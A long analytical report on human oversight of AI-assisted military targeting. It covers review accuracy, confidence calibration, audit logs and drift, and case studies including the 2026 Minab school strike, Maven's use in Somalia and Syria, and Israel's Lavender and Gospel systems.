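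A rough correction excludes the rounds in which cadets were already right. The advice was correct in about 258 of the 516 rounds, and cadets left their answer unchanged in 229 of those. If they were as accurate as they had been during practice, their first answer was already right in about 199 of the 258. That leaves about 59 wrong first answers that the AI could have corrected, and cadets kept about 30 of them. Even after this correction, they ignored good advice about half the time when they needed it.

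### What officers have told researchers

Most studies of experienced officers have measured their attitudes. *AI, Trust, and the War Room*, Paul Lushenko's 2025 experiment with members of the US military, was a conjoint study, in which people judge imaginary options whose features vary. This method can show which features make officers trust a system, but not whether they would notice its errors. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin summarise this research and an earlier study of cadets by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow. They say the people surveyed trust AI in theory but take a conservative view of how it should be used and overseen. Lushenko said in June 2026 that both the military and the public think people should oversee such tools, Small Wars Journal reported.

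People who want oversight are not necessarily good at it. The Air Force's DASH sprints came closer to testing whether people can catch a system's errors, but the published results do not include how often the crews caught a bad plan.

### When review makes the answer better

Suppose a machine is right with probability *a*. Reviewers wrongly override its correct answers at rate *o* and correct its errors at rate *c*. The team is then right with probability

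*a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Suppose a detector labels 1,000 vehicles and gets 900 right, so *a* is 0.90. If reviewers override 10% of the correct labels and fix 60% of the errors, they spoil 90 labels and repair 60. The team gets 870 right, or 0.87, which is worse than the detector alone. More cautious reviewers might fix only 50% of the errors but override just 2% of the correct labels. They would repair 50 labels and spoil 18, raising the result to about 0.93.

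Review improves accuracy only when (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *ao*, or equivalently when *c*/*o* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). The table shows how quickly this condition gets harder to meet as the machine becomes more accurate.

| Machine's accuracy | How many times larger *c* must be than *o* | Highest *o* that still helps if *c* is 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 40% |
| 90% | 9 | 6.7% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.6% |

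The corrected West Point figures give a rough idea of these rates. The cadets ended up wrong in about 30 of 258 rounds with correct advice, so *o* was about 12%. They ended up right in about 179 of 258 rounds with wrong advice, so *c* was about 69%. Reviewers with those rates would raise overall accuracy if the machine was right less than about 86% of the time, and lower it if the machine was right more often. But the cadets' advice was wrong half the time, and people who knew the machine was usually right would probably override it less and also catch fewer of its errors.

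Sending reviewers only the doubtful cases can improve the result. Suppose the detector gives low confidence to 200 of its 1,000 labels, and 80 of its 100 errors are among them. Reviewers who override 10% of correct labels and fix 60% of errors would spoil 12 of these 200 labels and repair 48. The team would get 936 labels right, compared with 870 if reviewers checked all 1,000. This depends on most errors getting low confidence scores, so it would fail if a snowstorm caused the detector to give wrong labels high scores.

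Another way to help reviewers catch errors is to give them information that the machine did not have. An analyst who looks at the same blurred image may make the same mistake, while a drone passing overhead could show what is actually there. A House bill introduced in July 2026 would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source other than AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). That should help reviewers catch more errors and reject fewer correct targets, provided the second source does not repeat the first one's data.

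### Whether explanations help

Designers often try to improve review by having the software explain its output, for instance by highlighting the part of an image that led to a label. The aircraft experiments did not test such explanations. In a 2025 review cited by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, Romeo and Conti found that the most effective designs prompt people to think critically about an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. On this evidence, an explanation is more likely to make reviewers accept an output than to make their judgments more accurate, unless it gives them something to check.

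Experiments can easily mistake greater acceptance of a system's labels for better review. Suppose an explanation makes reviewers more accepting, so that they override 4% of correct labels instead of 10% and fix 30% of errors instead of 60%. With a detector that is right 90% of the time, the team's accuracy rises from 87% to 89%, so the explanation looks like a success. But reviewers are catching half as many errors, and accepting every label would have given 90%. If snow then cuts the detector's accuracy to 60%, the team gets 70% right with explanations, compared with 78% without them. A useful trial would therefore report the share of correct labels overridden (*o*) and the share of errors fixed (*c*) separately, and include a period when the detector performs badly.

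An explanation can help a reviewer if it points to a fact outside the model. An analyst who reads "This label rests on an image taken six hours ago" knows to look for a newer image. An explanation like "The shape resembles a launcher" is less useful because it mostly repeats the label.

Training that aims to build confidence has a similar problem. Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that Air Force leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with AI agents. Comfort will lead operators to override fewer correct outputs, but they also need practice with wrong outputs to recognise them.

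### What else a reviewer is for

The formula treats all errors alike, but a commander would not. Suppose software nominates 1,000 vehicles for attack, of which 900 are launchers and 100 are civilian trucks. The first group of reviewers would reject 90 launchers and 60 trucks. Their overall accuracy is lower than the machine's, but they cut the number of civilian trucks approved for attack from 100 to 40. That is a good trade if sparing one civilian truck matters more than losing the chance to attack one and a half launchers. A commander might judge it differently if the launchers were about to fire on a city.

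Reviewers also consider matters the software does not assess. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, separates trust in a machine's performance from moral trust. A system might find enemy vehicles reliably without taking account of the civilians near them. An officer who trusts its labels would still have to judge whether an attack is lawful, as the ICRC insists, and someone has to be answerable for that judgement. So a commander cannot drop human approval just because the formula favours the machine. But the officer should spend the time on what the system does not assess, such as who is near each vehicle, instead of relabelling the vehicles.

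### The September 2026 hearing

On 16 September 2026, months after a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The five witnesses came from research institutes, a university and two human rights groups. One of those groups, Human Rights Watch, had already taken a similar position in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks, which argued that the speed and scale of military AI systems must fit what their users can mentally handle.

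No Pentagon official was on the witness list, and the department does not appear to have replied directly to the testimony. Hegseth had already given the department's general answer that spring, when he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ. In May, Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told a House committee that Maven's real breakthrough was technology built around how people make decisions under the pressure of endless data. In Task & Purpose, David Deptula, a retired general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, similarly distinguished between AI that supports the steps leading to a strike and AI that controls them.

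Hegseth addressed who approves a strike, but the witnesses were asking whether that person can stop a bad one. If an officer approves every nomination, *o* and *c* are both zero and the team is exactly as accurate as the software. Deptula's distinction between support and control then has no effect on which targets the force attacks, even though a person has signed for each one. Stanley may be right that Maven's design avoids this by giving people a clearer picture and more time. Testing this would require measuring how often its users reject wrong nominations, and no such figure appears to be public.

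## What users and supervisors need to see

A reviewer can reject a wrong target only if something on the screen or in another available source gives a reason to doubt it. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Journalists and UN investigators have pieced together much of how a headquarters that used AI decision support processed the school as a target. Most of their evidence about the American side comes from anonymous officials.

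### The strike and the inquiries

A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead in the Minab school strike, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to CNN reporter Zachary Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) cites Iranian officials who say that more than 175 children and teachers died. A group of senators wrote that this last figure would make the strike the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991, when US forces mistakenly bombed a shelter in Iraq.

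In September the UN mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that American forces carried out the strike and that the strike was a war crime. It found no sign that anyone used the school for military purposes. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) quotes the mission's view that the United States attacked "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". Two weeks after the strike, Human Rights Watch (2026) had already noted that an attacker has a duty to verify a target as far as feasible.

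The Pentagon does not appear to have published its own inquiry. A general from outside Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, submitted a first version in April. Bloomberg reported on 15 October that senior officials planned to hold it back until after the November midterm elections, and it was still unpublished on 23 October.

### How the school stayed on the target list

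The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. Satellite images show that a wall separated the school from the base by 2015, and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). American records continued to list the building as an IRGC facility.

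In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation. Officials reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years late.

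Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by 90%, according to Michigan Public (2026). These teams worked with commanders on target planning, checked that targets were military and helped draw up no-strike lists, which include schools.

As the war approached, planners added hundreds of locations to the target list. The Washington Post reported that Maven suggested targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates. It proposed roughly 1,000 targets for the first day, according to The Decoder. According to EconoTimes's summary, Bloomberg's September investigation found that the school was among the sites Maven recommended and that the software had cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes. No civilian-harm specialist assessed the site.

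Senior commanders then approved the strikes despite warnings in the databases that intelligence about possible targets was severely out of date. Cohen's sources say the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

Parts of this sequence are still uncertain. One of the Washington Post's sources said the building had been identified as a factory, while another knew only of an arms depot in the same area. Reuters reports that the UN mission said the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The other accounts do not mention this. If the mission is right, the staff had a second claim to verify besides the old database entry.

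### Wrong data and too much trust in Maven

In March, officials mostly blamed people and data for the strike on a school in Iran. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that analysts had overlooked small changes in satellite images and public information about the school. His sources said the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas a fixed base would have come from a list CENTCOM had kept for decades. A former senior defence official gave the Washington Post a similar account and warned against assuming that Maven had caused the mistake.

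People involved in the internal review spoke to Bloomberg in September. They agreed that the record was wrong, but said some CENTCOM staff had also placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations.

The two explanations are compatible. Maven took a wrong entry from the database and returned it as a recommendation, and staff who trusted the recommendation had less reason to look up the entry. The later account deserves more weight on this point, because the March sources spoke before the investigating general had reported. But neither account shows that a slower staff would have spared the school. The wrong entry had already survived several reviews in peacetime, when nobody was in a hurry. Maven's clearest effect was to increase the number of old entries that could go from the database to a commander in one day.

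Albergotti argues that AI could have prevented the strike, since an internet search would have found the school, which Reuters located even in Iranian business listings. He is probably right that software could have made this check. The military already had image recognition software that could compare old and new satellite pictures. But by his account, staff normally used it only after a reviewer flagged something odd, and a reviewer who saw only the outdated record had little reason to flag anything. The comparison would have been more useful if staff had run it on every entry before the reviewers started.

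### The age and origin of a target record

The analyst who prepares a target needs to see where the information came from, how old it is and whether any other record contradicts it.

The age of information can be hard to show because a record has several dates. Suppose an analyst labels a building from a 2013 image, a colleague copies the label into a new list in 2018, and an officer marks the entry as reviewed in 2025. In 2026, a screen that shows only the last review makes the information look a year old when it is 13 years old. The most important date is that of the last observation, when someone last looked at the building or a picture of it.

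A recent picture may still not be enough, because somebody has to compare it with the label. The New York Times reported that the images used for Minab were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. The wall, the separate entrances and the play area were in place by then, so if the report is right, the images could have revealed the mistake. Newer images were also obtainable. A satellite photographed the complex about 15 minutes before the time a provincial governor gave for the strike, although CENTCOM may not have had that picture.

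The origin of a label shows what it depends on. An analyst can't test an entry that reads only "IRGC facility", but if it reads "inside the fence of the naval base, from a 2013 image", the analyst knows to check whether the fence has moved since then.

Analysts also need to know who is responsible for a record. In the American database, each target has an identification number and an agency that must keep its record up to date. But a person familiar with the process could tell the Washington Post only that the agency responsible for the school's record was probably CENTCOM's intelligence staff or the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). If insiders are unsure, an analyst who doubts a record may not know whom to tell. In July Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked Hegseth what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and why the school "continued to be revalidated".

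Contradictions are the most valuable of the three, and the hardest to display when records sit in separate systems. The Los Angeles Times reported that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database. An analyst working on the Minab entry would have had to search another tool for a note they did not know existed.

### When three reports contain one observation

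Officers often read intelligence in written reports rather than database entries. Albergotti says Anthropic's Claude scans and summarises documents inside Maven, and a summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is accurate.

A model might summarise the file on the building with three dates as "Three reports identify the site as an IRGC facility". That is true, but two of the reports only repeat the first. Suppose a careful reader starts with even odds that the site is military, and a report of this kind is four times as likely to appear if it is military as if it is not. One report raises the probability to 80%. Three independent reports would raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. If two of the three are copies, the evidence supports only 80%.

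A better summary would read: "One analyst identified the site as an IRGC facility from a 2013 image. Two later documents repeat this. A 2019 note reports changes to the building." The model can write this only if it has the 2019 note and a record of which document drew on which. Readers also need a link from each sentence to the original document so they can check it.

Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires human analysts at American intelligence agencies to separate what their sources reported from their own assumptions and judgements. It also ties words to probabilities, so that "likely" means 55% to 80%. AI adds a third kind of statement, the model's inference, which readers could mistake for either of the others. If a detector gives a vehicle a score of 0.85 and a language model turns this into "very likely a launcher", the reader may assume that an analyst weighed the evidence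 and chose those words.

A report could avoid this by marking every statement as an observation, an analyst's judgement or a model's output, with the model's name and version given for each output. The mark has to stay attached when someone copies the sentence into a briefing. Otherwise a labelled guess can appear on a slide as fact within hours, and another model may later use that slide as a new source.

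### What a confidence figure means to the approving officer

The officer who approves a strike has less time than the analyst and sees less of the evidence. Software often condenses that evidence into a confidence figure, which is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches actual accuracy. For example, if a system is calibrated, about 90 of every 100 outputs given 90% confidence are right.

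Suppose a tool gives 90% confidence that each of 400 listed sites is still military. Before the war, analysts who cannot see the tool's scores check all 400 against new images and local records. They find that 360, or 90%, are still military. Then they sort the results by the age of each site's last observation.

| Last observation | Sites | Still military | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the past year | 300 | 291 | 97% |
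| More than five years ago | 100 | 69 | 69% |
| All sites | 400 | 360 | 90% |

The tool's confidence figures are accurate on average across the whole list but much too high for old records. A commander who approved all 100 old sites because of the 90% figure would expect ten mistakes but make 31. The tool should show a separate figure for old records, or no figure until someone has rechecked them. One analyst could check all 100 in 25 hours, at 15 minutes a site.

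With 69 right out of 100, the true share for old records could plausibly be between 59% and 77%. This range is narrow enough to show that the 90% figure is wrong, but too wide to calculate a good replacement.

A confidence figure would probably not have saved the school in Minab. The building was listed as an IRGC facility and stood beside a known IRGC base, so software that calculates confidence from the record would probably have scored it highly. The approving officer also needs to see which checks have not been done. For Minab, these might have included comparing a recent image, assessing civilian harm and searching public sources.

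It might also have included target vetting, an optional step in which analysts check the intelligence behind a target. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports it is unclear whether anyone started vetting them. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

The screen should use different words for a check that found nothing and a check that was not done. If the field for nearby schools is blank, an officer cannot tell whether an analyst searched and found none or whether nobody searched.

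### Why a visible warning can fail

Better displays would not solve everything, because the commanders in this case had a warning. The Pentagon's software for developing targets included alerts to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays CNN's reporting.

No public account gives the number of alerts, but an example shows why people ignore them. Suppose 600 of 1,000 targets carry a warning that the record is old, and six of those 600 are now civilian sites. An officer who opens every warning will find 99 harmless ones for each real mistake and may well stop opening them. Adding fields, dates and scores to the screen makes this worse if each one produces its own warnings.

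Suppose the software also searches other databases and public sources, and raises a separate alarm when one of them lists a different use for the building. Perhaps 30 of the 600 old records trigger it, including five of the six civilian sites. At ten minutes each, one analyst can check all 30 in five hours. The alarm misses the sixth site because no other source lists it, so someone should still check the remaining 570 records, starting with those in towns. That would take 95 hours, or five hours each for 19 analysts. A staff with weeks to prepare for a war has time for this, but could not do the same for a target that appears on the third day and may move within the hour.

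The 2019 note is the item most likely to have stopped the strike if it had appeared beside the target entry. A note that this building had changed, with a picture of the wall and the playground, is much harder to dismiss than a warning that a record is old, which applies to hundreds of sites and gives no particular reason to spare any of them. Military experts told Albergotti that the site would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as a school.

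Commanders in a hurry could have ignored the note too. A headquarters can make that less likely by having the software hold any target with an unresolved contradiction until a named officer resolves it or writes down a reason for going ahead. Senior officers would need a way to override the hold in an emergency, and some would overuse it. But an officer who has to type "another record suggests this is a school" above their own name has a strong reason to call and check first. The hold should apply only to specific contradictions, because if all 600 age warnings triggered it, staff would soon paste in the same reason for every target.

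### What changed in Maven after the strike

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has added more data from public sources, and staff must do more to review and update planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

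These changes address several of the failures at Minab by putting the search for contradictions before human review and using the public information that analysts missed. They support Albergotti's argument that software can catch mistakes people overlook. Nobody has published how many wrong entries the new checks have found, how many they miss or how often they raise a false alarm.

The main limit of Maven's flags is that Maven cannot correct the authoritative database. Suppose it flags a clinic that the database lists as a barracks, and an analyst removes the clinic from Tuesday's target list. The database entry still reads "barracks", so the clinic can reappear on Friday's list, and the analyst on duty has to catch it again. Staff who use the database through another system get no flag.

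A person, not the software, should correct the database, because the software would sometimes be wrong and an enemy could exploit it by registering a missile depot as a school on a public map. But the software's flag has to reach whoever is responsible for the entry, with a deadline, and stay visible to every user until that person accepts or rejects it. The analyst's note in 2019 had no such route. Unless the Pentagon has built one, an analyst who confirms a Maven flag today faces part of the same problem.

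### Versions, override rates and drift

Supervisors monitor a fielded system by measuring how it behaves, which does not require seeing every target. After dozens of changes, the first thing they need is a dated list of versions. Without one, they cannot tell whether a rise in errors on 10 May came from the war or from the update installed on 9 May.

They also need the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. It is easy to collect, but a drop in it is easy to misread. Suppose Maven nominates 1,000 targets a week, and reviewers reject 60 in the first week but only 10 in the fourth. The software may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped checking the recommendations properly. To find out, a separate team could thoroughly check a random sample of 200 approved targets each week.

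| | First week | Fourth week |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected by reviewers | 60 | 10 |
| Approved | 940 | 990 |
| Wrong in the sample of 200 | 2 (1%) | 12 (6%) |
| Estimated wrong approvals | 9 | 59 |
| Estimated wrong nominations in all | 69 | 69 |

If every rejected target was wrong, the software made about 69 mistakes each week, so it did not improve. The reviewers caught most of its mistakes in the first week and few in the fourth. A supervisor who saw only the falling override rate might have praised the software and cut the number of reviewers.

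At 15 minutes a target, auditing 200 targets takes 50 hours a week, and the team must finish before the strikes to prevent any harm. A smaller sample takes less time, but the team would notice problems later. If it checked only 20 targets a week, it would find no mistakes in more than a quarter of weeks, even when 6% of approvals were wrong.

Drift is a gradual change in the system's performance or in the data it receives. At Minab, the system's output could become wrong without any change to the software because the database did not reflect changes in the town. Supervisors can watch for this kind of drift without knowing which entries are wrong. For example, they could record each week the share of nominations that rely on observations more than a year old. If that share jumps from 10% to 50% as planners pull old entries into a new campaign, the system's earlier test results no longer apply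 to the targets it is proposing.

Most of these measurements need someone whose job is to look at them, and who should not depend on the commander who wants more targets. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades. As early as 2017, he could barely find people to fill the posts.

### Logs for the investigator

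After a mistake, investigators have to reconstruct what each person saw, which may differ from what the database shows by then. For every nomination, a useful log would include the source records and their dates, the software version, the warnings shown on screen and the name of anyone who dismissed a warning. The table lists the questions about Minab that such a log could settle.

| Question | What the log would need | Public answer so far |
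|---|---|---|
| Who or what first put the school on the first-day list? | Origin of each nomination | Maven recommended it, per EconoTimes; it was probably on an older list, per a former official in the Washington Post |
| Who dismissed the warnings about old data? | Each warning, with a name and a time | Senior commanders, per Cohen; no names |
| Did anyone request vetting or an image comparison? | Requests for checks and their results | Unclear |
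| How long did reviewers spend on this target? | Times at which each person opened and closed the record | None |

In October, retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision. No account suggests otherwise, but without these answers nobody outside the inquiry can tell how closely that person looked at the site.

Logs help only if the people who could use them are allowed to read them. After a notable strike, analysts normally carry out a third stage of damage assessment, in which they review all the imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered this stage for Minab by early July, and that CENTCOM had "locked down" what investigators learned from interviews, so only a handful of officers could read it. American forces were still striking Iran, and commanders could have used the findings to avoid repeating the mistake.

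An American official gave Cohen a different explanation. The official said the formal investigation was meant to replace the third stage because it needed to be independent of every agency involved in the strike, and that the later delay arose because the failures went back years and involved many people. Another of Cohen's sources replied that both reviews could have gone ahead at the same time.

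An investigation is more independent when the command involved doesn't run it, but the command can still issue safety warnings in the meantime. Civil aviation investigators publish urgent recommendations long before they decide what caused a crash. Within days, CENTCOM could have told every targeting staff in the military to recheck buildings on the edge of old bases. The changes to Maven suggest that CENTCOM eventually passed on some of what it had learned. Other commands, allied forces that use similar databases and the public still have no official account of which failure each change addresses.

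## What real operations have shown

The Minab strike shows how targeting went wrong in one case, but not whether AI support makes a whole campaign faster or more precise. Judging that requires data on the same measure with and without the software, and a record of which strikes used it. Armed forces seldom publish either, so much of what outsiders know comes from journalists and monitoring groups.

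### Somalia before and after December 2017

Project Maven's first software reached Somalia in December 2017, at Baledogle, an airbase used by American special forces in their campaign against the Islamist group al-Shabaab. The date comes from *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who interviewed hundreds of people for it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compared alleged American strikes in the two years before that date and the two years after, using data from Airwars, a group that records civilian harm.

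Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the full figures. The third row below is calculated from the first two.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum killed per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

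The Intercept published the same analysis under the title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but he did not conclude that Maven caused the extra deaths.

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. If strikes had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, 35 more than in the first period. The other 19 deaths came from a higher average per strike, and one or two unusually deadly strikes could account for all of them. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the numbers are small. If the true rate had been the same in both periods, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in four.

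The rules for strikes also reportedly changed in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, when President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". That removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. Donald Bolduc, the general who then headed special operations in Africa, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

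The first period therefore mixes 15 months under the strict rules with nine under the loose ones. A fairer comparison would start in March 2017, and the strikes the Pentagon announced allow a rough one. The Soufan Center, a security research group, counted 31 of these in 2017, already a record, and 45 by mid-December 2018. Even if all 31 came after the rules changed, the rate rose from a little over three a month for the rest of 2017 to about four a month in 2018. On these figures, strikes increased after Maven arrived, but perhaps by much less than the jump from 64 to 153 suggests. The two counts are not fully comparable, because Airwars also includes strikes that the United States never announced.

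Maven probably had little influence at first. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that the special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found it could sometimes help by spotting people and vehicles, although more than half of its detections were wrong. The second period therefore includes an unknown number of months when nobody was using the software.

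Counting deaths in Somalia is also difficult. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism gathered much of the pre-2019 data, so the main collector changed halfway through the second period. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that declared or likely American actions have killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007. The low end is below the 104 deaths in Shabibi's two periods, so the two counts apparently use different rules for which strikes to include.

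The figures in the analysis show no sign that Maven made strikes in Somalia safer for civilians, which makes the analysis a good answer to claims that it did. But looser rules could also have hidden an improvement. If the rules alone would have doubled the harm per strike, and better detection prevented some of that harm, the table would look much the same. Palantir told Shabibi that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the published reply contains no figures.

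### A van near Barisha

Maven's role is better documented in one strike in Syria. On 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was directed at the compound. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, writes that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack.

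The vehicle was a van carrying Barakat Ahmad Barakat and two friends. Barakat says they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The attack killed both friends, and Barakat lost his right arm.

NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) uses a confidential military report to reconstruct the minute before the attack. At 11:26 pm, troops saw the van approach an intersection where they had just fought. It turned towards the compound and drove 165 metres without any warning from the Americans. At 11:27, an aircraft fired warning shots about 15 metres in front of it. At 15 miles per hour, the driver had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road.

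The troops took the van's failure to stop as a sign of hostility. A pilot also thought a second explosion showed there were weapons on board, but the military's report could not establish what had exploded. Central Command judged the claim of civilian casualties "not credible" without contacting Barakat. The Pentagon later opened a second review and has never released the results.

Maven correctly detected a van on the road that people had missed, which would count as an impressive success in a test. The apparent mistake came afterwards, when soldiers had seconds to judge who was inside and what they intended. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on civilian casualties, told NPR that over 20 years American forces have killed many civilians they wrongly judged to be a threat. AI did not create that problem, but a tool that finds more vehicles gives soldiers more of these judgments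 to make, and it makes each one easier only if it also supplies evidence about the people inside.

A member of the Maven team has made the opposite argument about a 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians. Maven played no part in that strike. According to Kraus, the team member wrote that the ten would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI to analyse drone video. They might have lived if the software had recognised civilians near the target, not just marked the car, and someone had acted on the alert in time.

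### An admitted death in Iraq

Comparing strikes that used AI with strikes that didn't requires knowing which ones used it, and the US military has sometimes been unable to tell. It attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria on the night of 2 February 2024, after a drone killed three Americans in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that month that computer vision had helped identify threats. The military later accepted that the strikes had killed one civilian.

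Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, identified the civilian as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. He was standing a few metres from a parked car when the strike hit it. A military spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

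Even a clear answer about whether AI was involved might not have shown that the software was at fault. If the car was a real target, the detector was right and al-Rawi died because of the size of the blast or because nobody saw him. Investigators would also need to know which step failed. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology behind the choice of target.

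Tracking which targets drew on AI-generated intelligence would not be technically hard. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products. If that notice stayed with a target through to the strike record, the military could at least count strikes with and without it separately.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel has used two main systems to propose targets in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings and equipment, while Lavender lists people. In several earlier conflicts, Israel's air force had run out of targets, so proposing them faster removed a limit on the number of strikes.

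Aviv Kohavi, who headed the Israeli military until 2023, said that its targeting directorate had gone from producing 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day in the war of May 2021. The comparison is weak because it sets an ordinary year against days of intense fighting, and because Israel had created the directorate, with hundreds of soldiers, only in 2019. By one count, the AI system Gospel supplied only about 200 of the 1,500 targets that Israel struck in that war.

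*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, is the best-known account of the Lavender system. It relied on six intelligence officers, who said that the system at one point listed as many as 37,000 men as suspected militants in the war that began in October 2023. According to passages reprinted by Longreads (2024), the army knew that about 10% of the system's outputs were errors but still gave officers sweeping approval to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

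One person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or in nearly 3,100 hours at five minutes each. A 10% error rate on the full list would mean about 3,700 men wrongly named, though not all of them were necessarily attacked. The 10% figure reportedly came from checking a sample, and nobody has published the sample's size or how the checkers decided who was a militant. It also comes without a baseline, so lists that analysts compiled by hand may have contained more mistakes or fewer.

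The IDF, Israel's military, replied that it directs strikes only at military targets and follows the rule of proportionality. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of operatives eligible for attack. It also denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist. The IDF said its analysts must examine each target independently, according to The Washington Times (2024).

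Part of this disagreement is about words, because a database that ranks or marks people can work as a target list if officers use it as one. The rest may be a difference between orders and practice. An army can require independent checks while an officer with dozens of names to review spends 20 seconds on each. Logs of how long reviewers spent on each target would settle much of the disagreement. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judges that the evidence points to AI being used more for speed than for accuracy, but accepts that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

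Israel also changed whom it was willing to attack. According to Fortune (2024), before October 2023 the army assassinated only senior operatives, after a thorough assessment of each. Officers told +972 that afterwards it also attacked junior operatives, often at home with their families.

An example with invented numbers separates the two effects. Suppose an army attacks 100 listed men at home, each strike also kills four relatives, and ten of the men are not militants. The strikes kill 410 civilians: 400 relatives and the ten misidentified men. A perfect list of 100 militants would reduce that to 400. Attacking the same men only when they are away from other people would reduce it to ten, even with the flawed list. In this example, almost all the civilian deaths result from the rule of attacking men at home, so a debate about the list's 10% error rate would not address most of them.

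But the rule would have had less effect without the software. If analysts working by hand could name only ten junior militants in the same time, attacking them at home would kill 40 relatives. Because the software multiplies the number of times the army can apply its rule, the deaths cannot be divided into a share caused by the rule and a share caused by the software. The public evidence on Gaza makes it likely that Lavender and Gospel increased the number of attacks, but it does not show whether they made the average attack more or less accurate.

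### Iran: 13,000 targets in 38 days

Manson said in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran and about 6,000 in the first ten days. Klare reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets after 38 days, including more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets.

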